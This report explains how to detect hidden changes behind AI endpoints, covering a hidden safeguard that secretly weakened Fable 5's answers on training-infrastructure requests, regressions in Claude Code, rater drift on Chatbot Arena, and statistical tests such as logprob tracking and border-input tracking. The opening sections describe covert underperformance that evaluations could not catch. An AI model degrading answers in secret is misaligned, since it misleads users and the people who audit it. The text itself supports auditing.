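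Even a tester who triggered the safeguard might not have noticed, because its effect on a score, like that of small routing errors, would be smaller than the sampling error. A sample of 10,000 ordinary requests would contain about three weakened answers, which could lower the score by at most 0.03 percentage points. For a model that normally gets 80% right, the standard error would be about 0.4 points.

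Requests about training infrastructure would have produced many more weakened answers, but the tester would have had no unmodified Fable 5 to compare them with, so poor answers could have meant that the model was bad at the subject. A clumsy intervention might be easier to spot, and Anthropic mentions that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. But the public learned about the safeguard from the system card, not from a test.

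### Pledges and system specifications

The research organization Forethought argues that the case exposed a gap in how AI companies make commitments about their models. Companies publish documents describing how they train a model to behave. Anthropic's document, Claude's constitution, tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, rather than secretly underperform. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the hidden safeguard plausibly made the service secretly underperform, even though the behavior targeted in training had not changed.

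A company could use the same approach for other purposes. Forethought describes a model that becomes less honest about a sensitive subject, or starts to favor a particular government, when a classifier detects certain requests. The change could apply only to members of one political party, or even to one person, and the company could remove it quickly. Governments might also pressure companies to make such changes, as they have pressured social media companies over what people can post. Forethought does not claim that any of this is happening, and the Fable 5 case shows only that it is technically possible.

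Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation would then have clear grounds for whistleblowing. Companies would also have to disclose conditional interventions prominently, not deep in a system card. They could instead apply their existing behavior documents to the whole service or publish a "system spec" that describes how the model and everything around it behave together.

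Anthropic disclosed its safeguard on the day it released Fable 5, so only the pledge's requirement for prominence would have ruled out what it did. A company could meet both parts of the pledge by announcing a hidden safeguard in its launch post, and users would still not know which answers it had weakened. Applying Claude's constitution to the whole service would be stricter, because the service would have to make clear when it was not helping as well as it could.

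Outsiders would find it hard to enforce either commitment. Forethought calls the protection such pledges offer "rather weak" and expects independent verification to eventually replace them. Until then, a violation would probably become public only if an employee reported it.

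## What users notice, and how many trials a reliable comparison takes

People usually start to suspect a hidden change when users complain that a model has become worse. Sometimes the users are right, as when GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning in 2023. But users judge answers against their expectations, so they may also complain because their expectations have risen while the model hasn't changed. Telling these explanations apart requires ratings of unchanged models over a long period, from people who don't know which model they are rating.

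### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found such ratings in the public records of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or says that both are bad, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. The researchers kept only votes where both models were either dated snapshots or open models with one published set of weights, and excluded 23 names that could point to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

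For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, a tenth of the 17.1% average share. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Voters did not change their minds about which model was better. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. However, that share fell by several points in the first months of the 2023 data, when there were few votes and few models.

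The researchers explain the difference with a simple model of a vote. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the lowest quality the voter accepts. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

Suppose the answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the better answer, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though both voters rank the answers the same way. Voters who read more closely and notice more faults would also reject more answers, because they would see a lower q. We can't tell from the votes whether voters raised their thresholds or noticed more faults, and the researchers call both becoming "pickier".

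The average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%), so their standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

### Old voters, newcomers and other explanations

The rise could have come from a change in who was voting, for example if enthusiasts arrived first and skeptics later. To test this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each voter's votes over time. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes.

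Later newcomers were harsher too. Among first recorded votes, the chance of a "both are bad" verdict on the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. These people had no recorded history on the site, so they probably brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere.

Both results depend on identifying voters, which the site did by IP address, the network address of the voter's connection. Everyone in an office may share one address, so some of the "same voters" were different people. One person may also have several addresses, so some of the newcomers had probably voted before. This weakens the evidence about who became harsher, but not the evidence for the overall rise.

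People may also have started asking harder questions. When the researchers adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, the rise shrank only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. But the records contain no prompt text, so the researchers had to use labels that another language model had assigned.

Changes in the serving stack are harder to exclude. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open model with fixed weights, grew 5.9% longer each month, so either its settings or the questions must have changed. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had stable answer lengths. For pairs of those 8 models, the rise was 1.16 points a month, which is smaller than the overall figure, so other causes may account for part of the overall rise. Still, the estimate was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in 27.

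The voters were also people who enjoy comparing AI models, so the general public may have become pickier more slowly. The records end in August 2024, and the trend may have changed since.

### Correcting for rising standards

If verdicts on all models become harsher together, users can measure the shift on models that haven't changed and subtract it from the shift for the model they are checking. Suppose the share of "both are bad" verdicts rises over five months by 7 points for one model and by 6 points for pairs of other models, none of which changed. Subtracting leaves a rise of 1 point, which might reflect a change in the first model.

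Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on eighteen frequently judged models. Before the correction, the share rose significantly for seventeen of them, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked each model's ratings separately would have concluded that seventeen unchanged models were getting worse. The correction reduced the average to 0.19 points, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Verdicts on other unchanged models can therefore remove most of the shift. This doesn't prove that the voters caused it, because the correction removes anything that affects all models at once, including harder questions. The correction used every pair that did not include the model being corrected, so the result doesn't show how few models would be enough.

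A slow increase in complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed, since the same increase would be likely without any change. A sudden increase is somewhat better evidence, but it can also mislead. Rejections of unchanged pairs jumped by 5.0 points when GPT-4o was added to the site in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when another new ChatGPT model was added and traffic surged.

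### Claude Code in early 2026

Users who complained about Claude Code in early 2026 were right. The best-known complaint came in early April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She posted it on GitHub under a username that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked to her. According to TechRadar, she wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" and that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar problems.

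Laurenzo supported this with logs of more than 6,800 sessions. Ben Vanik posted an analysis with the same totals, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). VibeCodeHQ reports that he was working with Laurenzo on an open-source compiler. The analysis, which Claude itself wrote from Vanik's data, covers 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file.

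Between 30 January and 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for each edit it made. The ratio dropped to 2.8 over the following weeks and to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Users interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in March.

Vanik also had a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and made Claude keep working. It triggered 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before that date, and press reports repeated these figures. But the earlier count may be zero only because nobody was running the script. Its phrases were added one by one as Claude began to use them, and according to the analysis, the script was unnecessary in the earlier period.

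Logs are better evidence than memory because they record what Claude did at the time. But the work had also changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The baseline was small, with roughly 1,200 edits compared with 15,000 in the March period (calculated from the published percentages). It also started before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so it includes work by an earlier model. The logs strongly suggest that something got worse for these engineers, but they can't show how much of the difference a change to Claude Code caused.

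### What Anthropic confirmed

The analysis attributed the decline to reduced reasoning. Current Claude models write out reasoning before they answer, and Vanik's report linked the decline to a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing this reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. He said two other changes had affected how long Claude reasoned. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had set its own amount of reasoning on each turn (adaptive thinking), and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium.

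On 23 April Anthropic published a full account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the problems to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default effort was medium, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear it once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead the program cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
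- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt told Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The table compares what users reported or suspected with Anthropic's response.

| Users' claim | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse | Confirmed, along with two related products |
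| Anthropic had reduced the default effort | Confirmed |
| Claude was forgetful and repetitive | Confirmed, caused by the deletion bug |
| Usage limits ran out too quickly | Probably caused by the same bug |
| Hidden reasoning meant less reasoning | Denied, only the display had changed |
| The underlying model had become worse | Denied, the API was unaffected |
| The decline began in mid-February | Not explained by the three changes |

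Anthropic's explanation is weakest on the mid-February decline. In Vanik's logs, the ratio of reads to edits had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the default effort changed. Possible causes include the new model, Vanik's growing workload and adaptive thinking. In a reply to a different user, bcherny wrote that he had read five transcripts, all with effort set to high. He found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and he suspected that adaptive thinking had allocated too little. Anthropic's later account doesn't mention this.

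Some users also suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Vanik's report cites differences between hours of the day as evidence, but the pattern is erratic. In the later period, estimated reasoning was longer during working hours than off-peak, and the highest figure, for 1 a.m., comes from only 13 blocks of reasoning.

Anthropic explained the reduced effort in a message inside the program, so it was not strictly a silent update, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* reported that there had been no warning. The message did not reach everyone. One user replied to Cherny that he learned of the new default only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", and that he lost about a day as a result. Anthropic mentions no such notice for the other two changes.

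Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, noted that the complaints were about real problems, but that the models did not cause them. A developer who tested the same models through the API would have missed the problems that Claude Code users noticed.

Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It gave its account seven weeks after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had canceled their subscriptions and others said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic said that users who sent specific, reproducible examples had helped make the fixes possible. Such examples are much more useful than a general report of decline because someone else can run them.

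### How many trials a comparison takes

A fixed set of prompts removes the main weakness of the session logs, because the work stays the same. The tester runs the prompts in one period, saves the results and runs them again later with the same settings and scoring rules. The remaining difficulty is random variation. Suppose a service completes 80% of tasks in the first period. The number of trials needed in each period to detect a fall to a lower rate is approximately:

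n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two periods. The value z_α/2 is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real fall of this size 80% of the time. For a fall from 80% to 70%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290

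The tester therefore needs about 290 independent trials in each period, or 580 in total. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Trials needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 80 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 75% | About 1,090 |
| 77% | About 2,940 |
| 79% | About 25,600 |

Few people do enough comparable work to notice such changes reliably. Someone who gives a model 20 tasks daily should expect four failures a day at an 80% success rate and six at 70%. But even at 80%, they will see six or more failures on about one day in five. To detect the drop, this user would need about two weeks of records from before the change and two weeks from after it, with tasks of the same difficulty throughout.

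The formula also assumes that trials are independent. A tester who runs 29 prompts ten times each has 290 answers, but can learn little from them about other prompts. If the model consistently fails one prompt, ten failures provide almost the same information as one. Repeated runs still help detect whether the model's behavior on those 29 prompts has changed, as long as the tester doesn't apply the result to other prompts.

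A single problem, such as a faulty server, can also affect all the trials run on the same day. In the Chatbot Arena data, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that ignoring events shared by all votes in a week would have reduced their standard error from 0.18 to 0.07, making the result look more than twice as precise as it was. A tester should therefore spread the trials over several days and times of day. If the old snapshot is still available, it is better to alternate between the two versions over the same period.

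Testers may need fewer trials if they use the same prompts in both periods and compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 prompts in March and 71 in April, with 12 prompts going from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. A test that treats the months as separate samples finds that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). But if the model hadn't changed, the 15 switches should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would occur only about 3.5% of the time. This second calculation, McNemar's test, ignores the 85 prompts whose result stayed the same.

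### Testing every day

Frequent testing finds a fault sooner but produces more false alarms. If a tester checks an unchanged service once a day at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Anyone who tests long enough and posts only the bad days can make an unchanged model appear to decline. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so that each daily test in a month must reach the 0.17% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm that month at about 5%, but detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in a single comparison then takes about 590 trials per period instead of 290. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checking, can need fewer trials. A tester can also follow an alarm with a larger test using fresh trials, and report a decline only if that test confirms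 it.

### Public trackers

Several people publish daily measurements of coding tools, so users don't have to rely on impressions. MarginLab started measuring Claude Code after Anthropic's September 2025 account of its server bugs, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model providers, runs 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro each day in the latest release of Claude Code.

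*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker counts a change as statistically significant at 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350, and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400. A daily result can therefore reveal only a large drop in quality.

A tracker often misses changes just above these thresholds as well. If the true success rate falls by 4.8 points, the weekly threshold, the measured fall will cross it only about half the time, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall, the fall has to be about 1.4 times the threshold, which is roughly 20 points for a day of results, 7 for a week and 3.3 for four weeks.

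Anthropic's shorter-answers instruction, for example, was in place for about four days. MarginLab's schedule would produce about 200 results in that time, which gives a threshold of about 7 points. Even if the instruction lowered the tracker's score by the 3% that Anthropic measured on its own test, the drop would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. The deletion bug would be even harder to detect this way, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an automated benchmark normally works through each task without such a break.

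In early 2026, qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* pointed Hacker News readers to a significant drop of about 4% over a month in MarginLab's results. The drop exceeded the four-week threshold, so it deserved attention, but a tracker that checks a monthly result repeatedly has many chances to cross the threshold by luck. MarginLab also always uses the newest version of Claude Code. This matches what most users experience, but it means the results can't show whether a real drop came from a change in the program or in the model.

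In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown presents daily pass rates for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as a stock-style chart with 90% confidence intervals. Over 95 days, about nine or ten intervals should miss the true rate by chance. A stock chart also draws attention to day-to-day changes, which are mostly noise when samples are small.

The test computer can affect the results too. Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and tasks under six limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of trials to fail under the strictest limit, compared with 0.5% with no limit. A tracker that moved to a smaller machine could therefore report a decline of several points in an unchanged model. Running an open model with fixed weights on the same tasks and machine would help detect this, just as unchanged pairs revealed the shift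 on Chatbot Arena.

### Regression tests on one's own tasks

A public tracker doesn't test a user's own tasks, so a company that uses a model to sort insurance claims may find that its system has broken even though scores on every coding benchmark are unchanged. The company can look for such failures with a regression test, a fixed set of checks that developers repeat to see whether something that used to work still does.

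The best prompts come from the company's real work, and the test should send them through the same route, with the same system prompt, tools and settings that its users have, because a different setup may miss problems those users encounter. Many Anthropic employees, for example, used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the public version. Scoring should also check whether each answer meets the requirements of the company software that will use it, such as code without formatting, which GPT-4 mostly stopped delivering in June 2023.

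Tasks that the model almost always completes are particularly useful for detecting a breakdown. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 99% to 80% takes about 37 trials per period, compared with about 87 for a fall from 80% to 61%. These figures are rough because the formula is less accurate close to 100%. The set needs some difficult tasks too, because a model can become worse at hard work while still passing every easy test.

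Besides passes and failures, the company can record measurements such as answer length, number of refusals, time taken and number of tool calls. For programming, Vanik's ratio of reads to edits is a good example. If such a measurement changes on fixed tasks, the company has a reason to investigate even before the success rate falls. A change in everyday logs is harder to interpret, because people may have started giving the model different work.

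When people judge the answers, their standards can rise during the test, as they did on Chatbot Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference than unchanged models. A company can apply this by saving some answers from the first period and mixing them, unlabeled, with the new ones. If the judges give the saved answers lower marks than before, at least part of the apparent decline comes from stricter judging.

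## Statistical tests for a change behind an endpoint

Regression tests show whether a model still performs well on a company's tasks, but they need hundreds of trials to detect even a moderate drop in the success rate, and repeating them is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project called DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have therefore developed tests that check only whether answers differ from earlier ones, not whether they are right. These tests can use trivial prompts and very short answers, so running some of them every hour costs less than a dollar a year.

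### Comparing two sets of answers

A model has a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Let P be the distribution behind an endpoint in March and Q the distribution behind it in April. A tester can't see P or Q, only samples of answers from each, and has to decide between two hypotheses:

H₀: P = Q
H₁: P ≠ Q

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The tester calculates a statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the two sets of answers differ more. Answers vary at random, so the statistic will rarely be zero even if nothing has changed. The tester therefore also needs to know how large it can get by chance.

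In a permutation test, the tester pools the March and April answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the endpoint didn't change, the real split into March and April should look like any of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. The tester reports a change if the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 5%.

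If a model's weights are public, a tester can run the model privately and compare its answers with those from a commercial endpoint, so the two samples can come from the same date. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude, so they can only compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole passages of text. In its main setup, the tester chooses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue an extract from Wikipedia. For each prompt, the tester collects about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens each from each source. The tester samples at temperature 1 because greedy decoding would mostly reveal changes in the most probable token, while many users sample from the full distribution.

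The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are answers drawn from P, q and q′ are answers drawn from Q, and E is the average over all such pairs. Only pairs of answers to the same prompt count. If P and Q are the same, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the MMD is zero.

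Gao and colleagues use a kernel, related to the Hamming distance, that compares two texts position by position and counts the matching tokens. Suppose that, on average, two March answers match at 10% of positions, two April answers also match at 10%, and a March answer matches an April answer at 7%. The MMD is then 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.06. A permutation test shows whether 0.06 is more than chance would produce.

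This kernel can miss differences. Suppose P produces "red car" half the time and "blue bus" half the time, while Q produces "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word appears at each position equally often in both cases, so the MMD is zero although the two models never give the same answer. A kernel that counts only identical answers would separate them, but two 50-token passages are almost never identical, so a small sample might contain no matches at all. *AgentProv* (2026) uses exact matching to compare which tools an agent chooses, which is practical because each prompt has only a few possible choices.

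In simulations with ten samples per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It had a more than 50% chance of detecting fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test used Wikipedia text.

### An audit of Llama providers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They compared each endpoint with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged eleven endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. No test cost more than a dollar.

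Some of the differences were large. On Wikipedia text, the output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as Llama-3 8B's output differed from that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's answers were also less varied. Its three continuations of a passage about horror films all cited the same publisher and year, while the original model gave a different continuation each time. A change in sampling settings could cause the reduced variety as easily as a change in weights, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

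Only two of the nine companies disclosed that they altered their models' output. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks mentioned a form of caching. Together AI still passed every test, so either its quantization had little effect on these models or the test lacked the power to detect it. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

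An endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD of two sources and the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some pairs had a large MMD but a small accuracy gap, often because both sources failed nearly every problem in different ways.

### Logprob tracking

If an API returns logprobs, a tester can compare those instead of text. Chauvin and colleagues' method, logprob tracking, sends only the letter "x" and requests one output token and the logprobs of the most likely tokens. In their experiments, longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

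The logprobs vary a little between identical requests because of the rounding effects described earlier, so the tester needs several samples from each period. Suppose an API returns logprobs for two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the tester sends four requests on Monday and four on Tuesday.

| Request | "Yes", Monday | "No", Monday | "Yes", Tuesday | "No", Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | −1.32 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
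| 2 | −0.32 | −1.30 | −0.35 | −1.22 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −1.35 | −0.33 | −1.27 |
| 4 | −0.31 | −1.32 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Mean | −0.31 | −1.32 | −0.34 | −1.24 |

The statistic S is the average, over all tokens, of the absolute difference between the two means:

S = (|−0.31 + 0.34| + |−1.32 + 1.24|) / 2 = (0.03 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.055

There are 70 ways to split eight requests into two groups of four. Only two put all the Monday values in one group, the real split and the same split with the groups swapped, and every other split gives a smaller S. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, and the tester can report a change at the 5% level. With three requests a day there would be only 20 splits, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10.

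In this example, the probability of "yes" fell from about 73% to 71%. A user can detect this shift from the logprobs of eight requests. With only the chosen tokens, they would need about 6,700 answers from each day to detect it reliably, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for success rates.

APIs usually return 5 to 20 logprobs, and the list of tokens can change from one request to the next. If a token is missing from a response, the method assigns it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value can't be higher.

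### TinyChange

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes an open model and makes 58 altered copies by fine-tuning it, deleting weights, or adding random noise to them. The alterations range from a single training step to deleting every weight. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, producing 290 altered copies.

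One study compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a conventional benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher statistic when comparing the original model with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
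|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume one answer per prompt every hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The accuracy figures assume ten answers per prompt from each version, which would take ten hours to collect at one per hour. Collecting ten answers per prompt every hour would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking.

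Logprob tracking is far cheaper, but its advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain because the two intervals overlap. It was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected a change when about one weight in a thousand was missing, while the algebra questions required about one in sixteen to be missing and Model Equality Testing required half.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. After one training step, a LoRA update to one of the models was about 3,000 times smaller than an ordinary fine-tuning update, which explains the difficulty.

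Chauvin and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and they chose small alterations because they expect most real updates to be subtle. Model Equality Testing did much better on the larger changes that Gao and colleagues developed it to detect. The benchmark experiments also ran on the researchers' own machines, with simulated traffic from other users. A commercial endpoint may spread requests over several kinds of hardware and produce noisier logprobs.

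### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then used logprob tracking on commercial services. They sent "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them.

They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They used these thresholds instead of p-values because the test is so sensitive that p-values could flag trivial shifts. In the toy example, S was 0.055, so they would not have reported the change.

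The study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
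| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because most of the endpoints served open models, but they also changed more often. Endpoints from xAI, OpenAI and Azure had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, while those from the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years. Public weights don't guarantee a stable service, because a hosting company can still change the numerical precision, the software or the model itself.

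Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real updates. The researchers asked some of the companies about changes they had noticed by June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which fits the findings but doesn't confirm any particular change.

At least one of the changes may have been harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back. Two of the changes at free endpoints also appeared at the paid versions of the same models, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower than 37. But the strict threshold would have missed many small changes, so OpenAI's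 result of zero means only that none of its monitored endpoints had a large, abrupt shift in the first token after "x".

### Border inputs

Most APIs don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the chosen token, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely, so a small change in the model shifts the answer.

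A low temperature makes these prompts extremely sensitive. With two possible tokens, let d be the gap between their logits and T the temperature. The probability of the first token is then:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Suppose an update raises the gap by 0.01. The table shows the effect on a prompt where the tokens were tied (d = 0) and on the earlier "yes" and "no" example (d = 1).

| Temperature | Tied: before | Tied: after | Gap of 1: before | Gap of 1: after |
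|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 52.5% | 99.995% | 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, the update is almost undetectable with either prompt. At 0.001, the tied prompt goes from an even split to almost always returning the same token, so the change is obvious after a few requests. The other prompt returns "yes" every time, both before and after the update.

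The general result concerns the ratio between the shift in the probabilities and the random noise in the samples. For two tokens and a small change δ in the gap, the square of this ratio is:

SNR² = δ² × p(1 − p) / T²

If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 while T² approaches zero, so the ratio grows without limit. If they are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than T², so the ratio goes to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same for any number of tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

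Computers round logits, so exact ties can occur that would almost never happen if logits could take any value. Small numerical variations between requests can also change which of two nearly tied tokens has the higher logit. These variations interfere with most tests, but here they help the tester find prompts where the top tokens are tied or nearly tied.

### How B3IT works

To set up B3IT, the tester sends many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps the "border inputs", those that produce more than one first token. Trying each prompt three times finds border inputs with the fewest requests, unless more than three-quarters of the candidates are border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs per endpoint and sampled each 50 times to record the endpoint's normal answers. Each later check took three samples per prompt, or 15 requests.

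The simplest decision rule is to report a change if any token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. With only three new samples, this rule raises far too many false alarms. If a prompt normally gives two tokens equally often, all three samples will be the same token a quarter of the time, even if the model has not changed. With five such prompts, the chance of a false alarm in a single check is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

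The experiments therefore used a gentler statistic, the total variation distance. For each prompt, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token, and the results are averaged over the prompts. If a prompt goes from an even split between two tokens to just one of them, its distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. If it switches entirely to a new token, its distance is 1.

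On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Logprob tracking performed somewhat better than B3IT, so it is preferable when logprobs are available.

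### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

To find out how widely the method applies, the researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91. They had chosen inexpensive endpoints, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the result may not hold for the most capable models.

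A border input for one model is rarely useful for another. If a prompt worked on one endpoint, its odds of working on another were 2.4 times as high when the second endpoint had the same model, but only 1.07 times as high when it had a different one. A tester therefore has to search again for each model, and perhaps after each change.

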